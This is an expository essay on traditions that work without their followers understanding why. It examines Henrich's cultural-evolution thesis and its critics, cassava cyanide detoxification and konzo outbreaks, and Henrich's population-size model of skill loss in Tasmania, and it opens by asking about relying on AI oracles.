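# Traditions That Work Though Their Followers Cannot Say Why, and What They Imply for Relying on AI Oracles

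## What it means for a tradition to work without being understood

Some traditional practices protect people who cannot explain how they work. Cooks in parts of Amazonia process cassava, a starchy root that can release cyanide, for several days without knowing that cyanide exists. Elsewhere, pregnant women avoid certain fish without being able to say what toxin the fish may carry. An outsider can see the procedure and its good result, but the people who follow it give no reason for it or give a wrong one.

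Researchers mostly study how such practices arise as part of cultural evolution, the change over time in a population's beliefs and practices as people copy some practices more than others. The main modern statement is *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard. Its critics include the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin, the philosopher Ellen Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes.

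People may now come to rely in the same way on an AI oracle, an AI system that they consult and whose answers they act on whether or not they can follow the reasons. People have long lived by know-how they did not understand. Does this show that they could safely depend on answers they cannot understand?

### Variation, selection and copying

Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, describes the field's founding idea as the claim that cultural change is an evolutionary process. This process requires variation, meaning that people do something in more than one way; selection, meaning that some ways spread more than others because of their results or who uses them; and copying, meaning that learners reproduce what they see well enough for the differences to last.

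An invented example shows how a useful practice can spread without anyone understanding why it works. A valley has 100 households that live through the winter on stored beans, and weevils get into the jars. Ninety households store their beans plain. The other ten mix in hearth ash because someone's grandmother believed that ash keeps beans warm. She was wrong about the warmth, but in this valley ash dries out weevils. By spring, 90% of the ash households still have a full jar, compared with 60% of the others. Each young couple setting up house picks a household with a full jar at random and copies how it stores beans.

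In the first spring there are 9 full jars with ash and 54 without, so about 14% of the new couples use ash. If *p* is the share of ash users in one generation, the share in the next is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*)), which multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time. Ash users are a majority (56%) after six generations and reach about 86% after ten. By then the valley has a good way of storing beans, but its people explain it with a false theory about warmth and know nothing about weevils.

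Each of the three ingredients matters. If all 100 households had stored their beans plain, there would have been nothing to select. If the couples had copied neighbours at random, whether their jars were full or empty, the share of ash users would have risen or fallen only by chance. And if half of the would-be ash users had forgotten the ash, that share would have fallen from 10% to 7% in the first generation, and the practice would have died out even though it worked.

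Suppose everyone in the valley now uses ash. Somebody then starts sealing the jars with clay, and two generations later somebody else finds a better clay. This is cumulative culture, in which improvements build up over generations until the result exceeds what one person could invent alone. Derex (2021), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, adds the condition that human cumulative culture grows when people gradually exploit natural phenomena, meaning features of the world that produce reliable effects. The drying power of ash is such a feature, and the people of the valley have exploited it without noticing it.

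### Knowing how and knowing why

The bean-keepers know how much ash to use, when to add it and how to clean it off before cooking, but they do not know why it helps. A practice is causally opaque when its users cannot see how its steps produce the result. Causal opacity depends on the user as much as on the practice, since an entomologist would understand at once why the ash helps. Some steps of a procedure can be opaque while others are not.

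People can understand a traditional practice to three degrees. A person with no understanding can only say that this is how people do it. A person with partial understanding can connect a step to a noticeable effect, such as ash keeping weevils down or a step in preparing cassava removing its bitterness. A person with mechanistic understanding knows how the step works, for example that ash dries the insects out or that the cassava step removes cyanide. These differences matter when something has to change. If the ash runs out, the first person has no basis for choosing a substitute. The second can try other things and watch the weevils, which works as long as the noticeable sign and the real danger go together. The third can reason that any fine dry dust might work.

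The grandmother's theory about warmth does not count as understanding on this scale, though she may have felt that she understood. Acting on it, she would have wrapped the jars in blankets. Being able to predict what happens when a step changes is therefore a better test of understanding than having an explanation. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) similarly defines causal knowledge as the ability to predict the effect of an intentional modification, and reports a field study that used this definition.

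Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied bow-making among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers of north-central Tanzania among whom over 95% of men own a bow. They interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77, in five camps, and asked how small changes, such as a stronger pull or a larger gap between the string and the inside of the bow, would affect the arrow's speed or the bow's noise. Judged against engineering research, the answers were right about some trade-offs and wrong about others, and some design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men did no better than younger ones, which is a little surprising if a lifetime of making bows teaches a man how they work. The researchers also found no small group of experts who understood much more than the rest.

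This is good evidence that a sophisticated tool can stay in use when people only partly understand it. But it comes from one society and one tool, and interviews can show only what a man can state as a prediction. People also use technical reasoning, which is practical, often unspoken reasoning about how physical things will behave. A bow-maker may feel that a stave is wrong without being able to answer a question about it.

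Researchers also disagree about what should count as understanding. Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, distinguish seven grades of causal thinking, though three are enough here. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, calls the term slippery and finds it hard to separate technical reasoning from simple association (learning that one thing follows another). Much of the disagreement about how much traditional people understand comes from drawing that line in different places.

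### Henrich's thesis

Henrich starts by showing how badly clever people do without the right culture. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* retells his stories of European explorers, fit and often well educated, who starved where local people lived well. The know-how they lacked was intricate. Making an arrow in Tierra del Fuego took 14 steps, seven tools and six materials, and several of the choices look perverse to a newcomer, such as using a gnarled wood that the maker must first straighten. Henrich reasons that if raw intelligence could produce such a procedure, the explorers should have managed something like it.

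Henrich argues instead that people learn from others, especially the successful, the respected and the majority, and that over many generations this selects and combines practices into packages no individual could have designed. People then benefit from copying these packages faithfully, odd steps included, because a step that seems pointless may be the one that matters. He also thinks that, over a very long time, people who trusted what they inherited left more descendants, so humans evolved a disposition to copy, and that the practices even changed human bodies. For example, once people cooked, they no longer needed heavy jaw muscles.

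Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, emphasize the size and connectedness of populations. Larger populations produce more new ideas and lose fewer old ones by accident, and moderately connected populations do better than isolated or tightly connected ones. Too much contact lets an inferior solution spread before a better one has matured. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900 and almost vanished for a century after the Model T arrived in 1908.

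In the passages from his seventh chapter reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Henrich accepts that people take procedures apart, experiment and build causal models, but he holds that the models have usually come late. People had steam engines, hot air balloons and aeroplanes before they had good theories of them, and the working devices gave them something to theorise about. For most of human history, on his account, accumulated culture produced causal understanding much more than the reverse. This claim about proportions is harder to test than a claim that nobody understood anything.

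Even the critics accept much of this. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, find it very reasonable that culture explains the success of our species, but they complain that Henrich never says how the learning works in the mind. They also point out a tension in his account. He counts the ability to work out what an expert wants and believes among the skills that make people good cultural learners, yet a learner who does that is already asking what the practice is for. Mercier and Morin agree that culture passes down useful techniques that one person would struggle to invent, but they doubt that people copy blindly.

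Heyes sorts the wider dispute into two schools. The "California school", which includes Henrich, explains improvement by faithful copying and selection, while the "Paris school" explains it by learners using their own understanding to interpret and rebuild what they see. She thinks the Paris school has so far made better use of cognitive science, and that the California school has left open what goes on in a person who copies.

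### Four claims that people run together

Accounts of wise traditions often move, within a page or so, through four claims:

1. The practice works.
2. Its followers do not know why it works.
3. It arose by selection and not by reasoning.
4. Depending on such practices is safe.

Evidence for one of these is seldom evidence for the next.

Whether a practice works is the easiest part to check. Researchers can compare the health of people who follow it with that of similar people who do not, or measure what the procedure does, such as how much poison remains after each step. The evidence is often weaker, as in Henrich's discussion of spices, which the Notre Dame essay includes. His discussion rests on 4,578 traditional recipes that the biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman collected from around the world. Recipes from hotter countries used more spices, and more of those that kill bacteria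 best. Cooks also tended to add each spice at the stage where it would keep its strength. These patterns fit the idea that spices protect people from spoiled food. But the recipes contain no information about who fell ill, and hot countries differ from cold ones in many other ways, including what grows there.

We also have to say what a practice works for. Here, an adaptive practice is one that improves the health, survival or reproduction of those who follow it, whatever they believe about it. A practice can do what its users want and still lower their reproduction, as Clarke and Heyes mention of the contraceptive pill. A custom can also help a people survive without being truthful, moral or pleasant, which is the University of Notre Dame essay's objection to Henrich.

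To show that followers do not know why a tradition works, researchers need to ask them questions like the ones the Hadza bow-makers answered. They need to ask about each step separately, and to ask specialists as well as ordinary users. The fact that nobody mentions the chemistry is not enough. John Stuart Mill, who called a belief held without its reasons "a dead dogma, not a living truth", would have objected to the ignorance even where the practice worked. His objection is about how people ought to live, so measuring poison levels would not answer it.

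Whether a practice arose by selection or by reasoning is a question about its history, which is usually lost. People's present ignorance of why the practice works cannot settle the question, because the inventor may have known why a step mattered and her descendants may have kept the step but forgotten the reason. Nor does ignorance of the underlying reason show that people are copying blindly. Mercier and Morin suggest in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that people may carry out the last steps of cassava processing simply because they like the taste.

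Processes other than selection also have to be ruled out. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* contrasts selection with guided variation, in which individuals change a practice through their own learning, as when a bean-keeper fills one jar with ash and one without and compares them in spring. In principle the two can be told apart, because selection changes only how common the existing versions are and so stops when everybody does the same thing, while guided variation continues. *Culture without copying or selection* describes a third process, convergent transformation, in which people's small changes tend in the same direction for any number of reasons, without insight and not necessarily for the better. For example, the valley's households might drift towards pale ash because it looks clean.

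These are hard to tell apart in real cases, as Morin concedes about his own work in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*. He had studied how portraits came to show sitters looking straight at the viewer. Painters may have copied the most successful portraits, or each painter may have taken his elders' style a little further. The right description depends on whether one counts portraits or painters.

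Even where selection did operate, we still need to explain why it favoured the better version. The bean valley example has an explanation built in, because couples ask people with full jars. Clarke and Heyes argue that Henrich must supply one for real cases, since on his account the copiers cannot recognise good design. Copying old or respected people might work if they happen to own better tools. But if an elder's tools are better because she spent forty years tinkering with them, her tinkering explains much of the improvement. Clarke and Heyes also find four processes mixed together in Henrich's examples: people copy better tools, genes suited to a world with those tools spread, people convert to whole packages of customs, and some groups outbreed or outlive their rivals. Each would need its own evidence.

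The claim that it is safe to depend on such practices is the broadest, because it covers a whole class of practices and the future as well as the past. Supporting it would require a count of all the practices people have followed without understanding them, including those that did nothing and those that did harm, with some idea of how bad the harm was and how long people took to abandon its cause. A list of remarkable successes, however long, cannot provide this, because nobody collected the practices at random.

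The count would also have to include the losses during the sifting. In the first winter of the bean valley, 36 of the 90 households that stored their beans plain ended with an empty jar, and the use of ash spread because people could compare those jars with their neighbours'. The ash would protect the valley's beans only while weevils were the trouble. If a mould arrived that grew well in ash, households that didn't know what the ash was for would discover the problem only when they opened their jars in spring, as their ancestors had with plain storage.

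## Cassava processing and what its practitioners know

Unlike the bean-keepers, who could open a jar and see that it was empty, people who eat cassava cannot see the cyanide in it. The root has therefore become a favourite example for those who think people follow useful traditions on faith, and Mercier and Morin quote philosophers and popular writers who use it that way. The example is worth examining because researchers have measured the poison, asked cooks about their work and recorded what happened when people cut the processing short.

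### How the root makes cyanide

Cassava, also called manioc, is a staple for more than 750 million people. *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems* (McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues, 2010) describes it as the only staple food crop that can kill people who prepare it wrongly. The plant stores a compound called linamarin inside its cells and an enzyme, linamarase, in the cell walls. When an insect chews the plant or a cook grates it, the cells break and the two mix. Linamarase turns the linamarin into acetone cyanohydrin, an unstable compound that breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide, a poison that stops cells from using oxygen.

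Linamarin, cyanohydrin and free cyanide are together called cyanogens. Researchers measure them by the milligrams of hydrogen cyanide that a kilogram of root could release, which ranges from under 10 to over 500 depending on the variety. Varieties below about 100 are called sweet, and people can eat their roots after ordinary boiling or roasting. Varieties above that are called bitter, and ordinary cooking does not make them safe, because heat disables the linamarase but leaves the linamarin intact, and gut bacteria can then release the cyanide.

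Effective methods first break the cells, by grating the root or soaking it until microbes soften it. Cooks then press, rinse, dry or heat the pulp to remove the cyanide. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization says many traditional techniques appear designed to bring the enzyme into contact with the compounds it breaks down. The first people to grate cassava knew nothing of enzymes, so the apparent design needs another explanation.

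Cassava roots spoil very quickly after harvest, and grating and pressing turn them into flour or bread that keeps. McKey and colleagues describe a hypothesis that early growers processed sweet, less poisonous roots for storage, and that the same processing also removed the poison. More poisonous plants could then spread through the fields, because they resist pests better and yield more. Researchers do not yet have the genetic data to tell whether sweet varieties came first, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, nobody had to work out how to make a deadly root edible, because growers were already processing cassava before its roots became deadly.

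### The Tukanoan method

The Tukanoans live in north-western Amazonia and rely on bitter cassava. Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, explain this puzzling choice partly by the higher yields of the more toxic types. They also found that a Tukanoan woman choosing a variety thinks mainly of the food she wants to make from it. The work is heavy. In Henrich's account, which draws on the fieldwork of the anthropologist Darna Dufour, women spend about a quarter of their day detoxifying cassava, and getting from root to bread takes several days:

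1. They scrape the roots and grate them to a pulp, which breaks the cells and lets the linamarase reach the linamarin.
2. They wash and squeeze the pulp, which separates it into liquid, starch and fibre.
3. They boil the liquid, which drives off its cyanide, and drink it.
4. They leave the starch and fibre to stand for about two days, and the mass ferments.
5. They bake the starch and fibre into bread.

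Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at successive stages of processing and found that it dropped at each one until a negligible amount remained. McKey and colleagues, citing her work, say Amazonian methods typically remove 97 to 99% of the cyanogens.

*Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* gives figures for a Brazilian flour that workers grind, press and roast. The fresh root held 160 mg of total cyanide per kilogram, which fell to 149 after grinding, 68 after pressing and 5 after roasting. Grinding barely lowered the total because it mostly changes the poison into forms that the later steps can remove, and total cyanide includes linamarin, cyanohydrin and free cyanide. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* rates pounding or crushing as the most effective way of removing linamarin for that reason. A cook who measured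 total cyanide after every step and dropped the step that reduced it least would wrongly drop grinding.

Mercier and Morin quote a reader of Henrich who concluded that the whole process fails if a cook skips a single step. That is probably true of the grating, but skipping the last step would leave some cyanide in the bread. How much that matters depends on how often people eat the bread and what they eat with it.

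### What people notice and what they cannot trace

A large dose of cyanide from cassava makes people ill soon after the meal, so they can connect the illness with the root without knowing any chemistry. *Cyanide and Cyanogenic Compounds* lists symptoms including dizziness, headache, abdominal pain, vomiting and sometimes seizures, and the poisoning can be fatal.

Taste also gives some warning. *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels* reports a study in which 28 farmers predicted the taste of the varieties they grew and scored roots for bitterness by tasting the tip, and researchers then measured the cyanogens. The 492 roots came from ten common varieties. Roots from varieties the farmers called "cool" averaged 29 mg of cyanogens per kilogram, while those from varieties they called bitter averaged 153. The farmers' sorting was a good but imperfect guide,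 since one root from a cool variety contained 123 mg per kilogram, which is over the usual limit for sweet cassava.

People who live with bitter cassava know that it is dangerous raw. Rival (2025), in *Amazonia's Cassava and Manioc Through Historical Times*, recalls visiting a farm on the upper Rio Negro in Brazil in 2009 with two Waorani friends from Ecuador, whose people grow sweet cassava. When one of them, Omari, dug up a root to taste it, the farmers' daughter shouted at her to stop because she might die. Omari clearly did not believe this, even after Rival explained that it was a different kind of cassava. Rival wrote the episode down largely from memory about 15 years later, but its main point is easy to accept, because Omari had grown cassava all her life and had good reason to think it harmless. The farmers believed it was dangerous because their parents or grandparents had learnt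 to grow and process bitter cassava from native Amazonians during the rubber boom, and seem to have learnt of the danger at the same time.

The cooks partly understand why they process cassava. They know that the raw root poisons people and that processing makes it edible.

Cyanide from cassava can also do harm slowly. The body can turn small amounts of it into thiocyanate, which is less toxic and easier to excrete. The conversion uses up sulphur, which people get from protein, and thiocyanate disturbs the thyroid and can cause goitre, a swelling of the neck, in people who get little iodine. Some people who eat a lot of badly processed bitter cassava for a long time, with little protein, develop konzo. *Konzo* describes the disease as a sudden, symmetrical and irreversible paralysis, mainly of the legs. In Nigeria and elsewhere, eating badly processed cassava for a long time can also lead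 to tropical ataxic neuropathy, which, according to *Plant cyanogenic glycosides*, damages sight and hearing and makes people unsteady on their feet.

More recent work points to a less visible harm. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* (2024) reports that in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, schoolchildren in areas with konzo do worse on measures of cognition than children elsewhere, even if they do not have konzo. The damage may begin when infants move from breast milk to cassava porridge, at about one year old. Regions with konzo are also poor in other ways, which could explain some of the difference, but a study that followed exposed children over time also found a long-term decline.

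A mother has little chance of tracing any of this to its source. There is no single bad meal to remember, and neighbours who eat the same cassava with more fish or beans may stay well. If everybody in the village eats it every day, she has nobody to compare her children with.

### Henrich's argument from the unseen harm

Henrich's argument depends on the difference between these two kinds of harm. He imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides to think for herself. She concludes that the processing is meant to remove the bitter taste, tries leaving out some steps, and finds that a shorter, easier method removes the bitterness just as well. She now has more time for her children. Years later, her family begins to suffer from chronic cyanide poisoning, and she has no way of knowing why.

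Henrich's argument assumes that the early steps remove the bitterness and the acute danger but leave a harmful residue, that the last steps remove this residue, and that the women cannot learn this from experience. He supports the third assumption by pointing out that they have rarely or never seen a case of poisoning, because the method works. Even if goitre and nerve damage were common, he adds, the women would find it hard to connect these conditions with cassava. Henrich infers that they still do the last steps because everyone does, out of an evolved disposition to copy that he ascribes to all humans. The mechanism he has in mind is conformist transmission, which means copying the majority more often than its share of the population would predict.

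Nobody needs this inference for the early steps. As Mercier and Morin point out, these steps make the food less bitter and stop it from making people violently sick, so people who learn them from their culture can see what they are for, even though the steps were hard to invent. The argument for faith rests on the last steps, and on the premise that the women have no other reason for doing them.

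### A sourer loaf

Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether the extra days simply made better bread. She replied that they did, because the delay improves the fermentation, gives the bread a more sourdough taste, and makes its texture more bread-like, which people prefer. People often commented on how well a particular woman made bread, in both taste and texture. Dufour added that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort".

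The quarter of a day that Henrich cites goes on scraping, grating and washing the cassava, which have obvious benefits. The step whose benefit is invisible only requires leaving the starch and fibre alone for a couple of days. Mercier and Morin compare it with the hours they spend caramelising onions. Other findings are consistent with taste playing an important role. Bitter varieties are sweeter than the others after processing, and the Tukanoan women Wilson and Dufour studied choose a variety by the food they plan to make. França (2025), in *Fermentative processes of the agricultural food system in the Upper Rio Negro*, describes Tukano and Baniwa women making fermented cassava drinks with a skill that mothers pass to daughters and through which they express intention and distinction, so they are hardly fermenting cassava by rote.

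Mercier and Morin themselves say that the reply does not settle the matter. Many food preferences are acquired, and people everywhere tend to think their own cooking is best. Dufour described the Tukanoans' strong preference for the taste as cultural. Perhaps they let the dough stand because everyone else did, and came to like the taste because they grew up with it. Their preference would then be a result of the copying and could not explain it.

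Mercier and Morin propose giving people from various cultures sour bread made from cassava that has stood for a few days and bread made from cassava that has not, to see whether they reliably prefer the first. If people new to the food strongly preferred the sour bread, that would mean taste is enough to keep the practice going, without faith in tradition. If they were indifferent or disliked it, that would support Henrich's account, but only slightly, since children can acquire a taste for it at home without any special tendency to copy the majority. Neither result would show how the practice began.

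Even if the women wait only because they prefer the taste, they still do not know that waiting protects them. The sour loaf they like would be safe by luck, or because communities with other tastes did less well. A cook who found a quicker way to make a sour loaf might get the flavour without the protection.

### Whether the last steps explain Amazonian health

Henrich's story also depends on careful processing being what keeps Amazonians free of chronic poisoning. Konzo has never turned up in South America. McKey and colleagues think processing is part of the reason, but they note that many African methods remove about as much of the poison, and that products from both continents contain some residue. They suspect that Amazonians cope better with the residue because they eat fish, which supplies the sulphur the body needs to dispose of cyanide and the iodine that protects against goitre.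 Dufour (1991), in *Diet and nutritional status of Ameridians*, likewise describes Amazonian diets as cassava and plantains with good protein from fish, game and invertebrates.

McKey and colleagues could find no South American studies of cyanide products in blood or urine, so they do not claim to understand the difference fully. If fish matters as much as they suspect, the whole diet protects people, and Tukanoans who kept every step of the cassava method but gave up fish could still fall ill. McKey and colleagues worry about this because mercury from gold mining and land clearance is making Amazonian fish less safe to eat.

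### Cassava in Africa

Cassava reached Africa more than 400 years ago, and McKey and colleagues think the knowledge of how to use it safely probably did not arrive intact. Poisoning may well have been widespread at first. African farmers later developed their own detoxifying methods, some quite different from the Amazonian ones and often just as effective. They had much less time than Amazonians, who have had about 8,000 years since cassava was domesticated, which suggests that such methods do not need thousands of years to develop. Nobody recorded how the farmers did it, so we cannot tell from the history how much the methods owed to experiment and how much to copying.

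Nigeria is a clearer case of people who do the right thing without knowing of the danger. In one survey that McKey and colleagues cite, over 90% of farmers and 70% of food processors did not regard cassava or its products as toxic, whereas the Rio Negro farmers knew that the root could kill. Yet Nigerians make gari, a granulated cassava food whose preparation removes cyanide more effectively than most methods. Their ignorance has probably done little harm while people keep to the usual method, although another study estimated that 9% of Nigerians had low-level cyanide poisoning.

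New markets and hunger have both broken such arrangements. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a new road to the capital made cassava the main cash crop, people shortened the processing, and konzo followed. The best-known case caused by hunger comes from northern Mozambique.

### The outbreak of 1981

In 1981, during a severe drought, people in Mozambique's Nampula province began to lose the use of their legs from a disease called konzo. In Acordos de Lusaka, a village in Memba district, 34 people in every 1,000 developed it that year and 4 in every 1,000 the next, according to the studies gathered in *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region*. The epidemic led doctors to connect konzo with cyanide from cassava. The review *Konzo* lists 2,123 reported cases in Mozambique from 1975 to 1993, and 6,788 across Africa up to 2009.

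A reader of Mercier and Morin's essay posted a passage from *Factfulness* in which Hans Rosling, a district doctor in Mozambique during the outbreak, tells how he found its cause. The local cassava needed three days of processing. Rosling writes that everyone had always known this, so nobody had ever heard of anyone being poisoned or seen these symptoms. Then the harvest failed across the country and the government offered record prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields. The official investigation, as McKey and colleagues report it, found that people had cut short the sun-drying. The accounts differ in detail, but hunger is central to both.

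Mercier answered the reader that these symptoms seemed acute, in which case people could easily have known why they should not eat raw cassava. But Rosling was describing konzo, a paralysis that follows prolonged exposure. By his account, the villagers knew the three-day rule and perhaps had a general idea that unprocessed cassava was bad, but they did not know that skipping the rule could cripple a child for life. This supports one of Henrich's points, that a method that works well removes the evidence of what it is for.

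Better knowledge may not have prevented the outbreak. McKey and colleagues conclude that such disasters come mostly from farmers' lack of choice and much less from lack of knowledge. A family that knew about konzo might still have eaten the roots because it had nothing else, though it might also have thought harder before selling the last of its processed cassava.

Besides making people hurry, the drought made their diet more toxic. Cassava plants short of water make more cyanogens, and bitter varieties survive when other crops die, so people ate more cassava and had less protein to protect them. Flour from markets in northern Mozambique contained about 40 parts per million of cyanide in a normal year, four times the World Health Organization's recommended limit, and 100 to 200 in a drought year. Even a household that kept strictly to the three days would probably have eaten more cyanide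 than before. On the coast, where people had fish, the epidemic was milder. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* (2021), on the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, also finds a prominent role for nutritional status.

For these reasons the 1981 outbreak is weaker evidence about traditional steps than it looks. It shows that the processing matters, but it cannot show how many cases came from the shortened drying and how many from the stronger poison or the poorer diet. It also does not test the Tukanoan resting step, which is what Henrich and his critics disagree about.

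### The wetting method

Scientists at the Australian National University later devised a method that suits poor households. A cook mixes cassava flour with water, spreads it in a thin layer and leaves it for a few hours before cooking. The linamarase left in the flour breaks down the remaining linamarin, and the cyanide escapes into the air. The university's announcement, *New method of cyanide removal to help millions* (2007), said the method makes cassava much safer for people who would otherwise starve.

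In September 2012 researchers and local leaders chose three villages in Nampula that konzo had hit hard, one of them Acordos de Lusaka. The researchers report in *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* that the method reduced people's cyanide intake, and they conclude that it may prevent konzo in future droughts. Their caution is warranted because konzo comes in bursts, so a trial in ordinary years can measure cyanide but has few cases to prevent. Acordos de Lusaka had seen only two new cases in the previous two decades. By then it was close to a booming economic area, and money for other food is a likely reason, though the researchers did not test the connection.

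Wetting cassava flour has much in common with the Tukanoan practice of letting cassava rest. The woman who does it has to wait, and she may never see the slow harm that waiting prevents. But researchers have measured the cyanide in the flour before and after wetting. If a drought doubles the cyanide in the roots, they can test whether the usual few hours are still enough and tell her to change the routine. A three-day rule handed down from grandparents includes no way to make that correction.

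In *CRISPR-Cas9-mediated knockout of CYP79D1 and CYP79D2 in cassava attenuates toxic cyanogen production* (2023), other scientists describe editing cassava's genes so that the plant makes less poison. They note that processing is laborious, that in Africa the work falls mainly on women and girls, and that droughts are likely to become more frequent and severe. African women farmers cited by McKey and colleagues nevertheless preferred bitter cassava, because rodents and other pests leave it alone, children and young men do not steal a root that they would have to process at once, and the labour of processing it reduces the obligation to share it with neighbours.

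## How tools and techniques improve without being understood

Nobody recorded how cooks in Amazonia or Africa developed their ways of processing cassava, so cassava cannot show whether a technique can keep improving while its users understand it poorly. Researchers have studied this question with a mathematical model of copying, laboratory experiments in which one student after another improves a simple device, and interviews with craftsmen.

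### Henrich's model of skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, set out to explain how a population could lose useful skills even though its members always tried to learn from the best. He imagines *N* people who practise some skill, such as net-making, and gives each of them a score, *z*, for how good they are at it. In every generation each learner tries to copy the single most skilled person, here called the master. Nobody copies perfectly, and two numbers describe what goes wrong:

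- *α* (alpha) is how far below the master the typical learner ends up. It is large for skills that are hard to pick up by watching.
- *β* (beta) is how widely the learners' results scatter. It is large when people guess, misremember or experiment in different ways.

Henrich assumes that the learners' scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. Most learners fall short of the master, but a few in the tail do better, through luck or a successful experiment. The next generation then copies those few as its masters.

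Whether average skill rises or falls then depends on two distances. One is the master's lead over the average person. When *N* people's scores follow this curve, the best of them stands on average *β* ln *N* above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 100 people the lead is 4.6*β*, and with 1,000 it is 6.9*β*. The other distance is the learners' loss. The average learner ends up *α* − 0.577*β* below the master, and the 0.577 (Euler's constant) appears because the few very good results in the tail pull the average above the typical result. The change in average skill from one generation to the next, Δ*z*, is the lead minus the loss:

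Δ*z* = *β* ln *N* − (*α* − 0.577*β*) = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Average skill grows if this is above zero. Dividing by *β* and rearranging gives ln *N* > *α*/*β* − 0.577, so skill grows only if there are more than *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577) learners, and decays if there are fewer.

If *α* is seven times *β* for a skill, the threshold is *e*^6.423, or about 616 learners. With that many, the master stands 6.42*β* above the average person and the average learner falls 6.42*β* short of the master, so average skill stays the same. With 1,000 learners it rises by about 0.5*β* per generation, and with 300 it falls by about 0.7*β*.

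The ratio *α*/*β* works as a measure of difficulty, and the number of learners needed climbs steeply with it:

| Difficulty (*α*/*β*) | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | about 83 | +2.5*β* |
| 6 | about 227 | +1.5*β* |
| 7 | about 616 | +0.5*β* |
| 8 | about 1,670 | −0.5*β* |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −1.5*β* |

At a difficulty of seven, any one learner has about one chance in 1,100 of beating the master. Among 616 learners there is a 43% chance that somebody does, so in more than half of all generations nobody matches the old master. The craft holds steady because occasional large improvements make up for the losses in the other generations.

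People in this model don't need to know why a net is good. They only need to recognise who makes the best nets, and Henrich assumes they can. Mistakes even help, since a larger *β* means more very good results as well as more bad ones. But understanding could easily affect the results. A master who could explain her method would probably lower *α*, and a learner who could reason about nets would try better experiments, which would add to the very good results. Henrich allows that in simple skills, the typical learner may surpass the master through their own experience. He thinks this is rare for things like kayaks and blowguns, because people make the obvious improvements within a few generations and the remaining ones are hard to work out. The model shows that skill can accumulate without understanding, but not how much of the skill in any real craft accumulated that way.

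Henrich gets much the same result with a different curve for the scores. If people copy the master only some of the time and otherwise copy their parents, average skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. That last result holds only if children lose nothing, on average, when they learn from their parents, which seems optimistic for a skill that is hard to copy from a master.

### The dispute over Tasmania

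Henrich built the model to explain how technology changed in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Mainland people 200 km to the north had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. Henrich argues that the Tasmanians had lost some of these tools and had never developed others. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. About 3,000 years later there was one for every 15, and bone tools then vanish from the record. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

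The model predicts a mixture of gains and losses when *N* falls. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at contact, leaves out children, allows for men and women doing different work, and arrives at roughly 1,000 potential learners for any one skill, or 800 without the elderly. By his formula, a pool of 4,000 learners can sustain skills up to a difficulty of about 8.9, while a pool of 1,000 can sustain them only up to about 7.5. Skills between those limits would have improved before the seas rose and decayed afterwards, while easier ones would have kept improving. The model fits only in outline, because nobody had measured *α* or *β* for any actual tool, though Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists might.

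Other researchers had suggested that the Tasmanians stopped making things they did not need in their climate. Henrich responds that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived ten degrees further south in a similar landscape and hunted similar animals, used bows, nets, bird snares and sewn capes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger populations to the north. He adds that the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples.

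Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticise both the model and Henrich's use of it. They report simulations in which the link between population size and skill disappears when learners copy the most common behaviour or only a parent. They say field studies suggest that parents are the main teachers in small societies. They also object that Henrich treats a person's skill as fixed, although people in a population with few gifted learners could practise more.

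Their argument about the tools is more damaging. Bone points, they say, are the only type of artefact we know the Tasmanians gave up, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After the Tasmanians stopped making them, they still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mined and traded ochre, and learned long songs and dances. If isolation had made them lose the harder skills first, they should have stopped making canoes before they stopped making bone points.

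Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that other models, including some in which people copy the majority, make similar predictions without the disputed assumptions. They also interpret the field studies differently, arguing that children learn first from their parents and later switch to someone better if they see one, especially in skills where people differ a lot. The reply does not address the bone points. Henrich's 2004 article offers a possible explanation, that Tasmanians may have used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing and stopped making the tools when they stopped making the clothing. But clothing leaves few traces, so the case would then rest on a loss that archaeologists have to infer.

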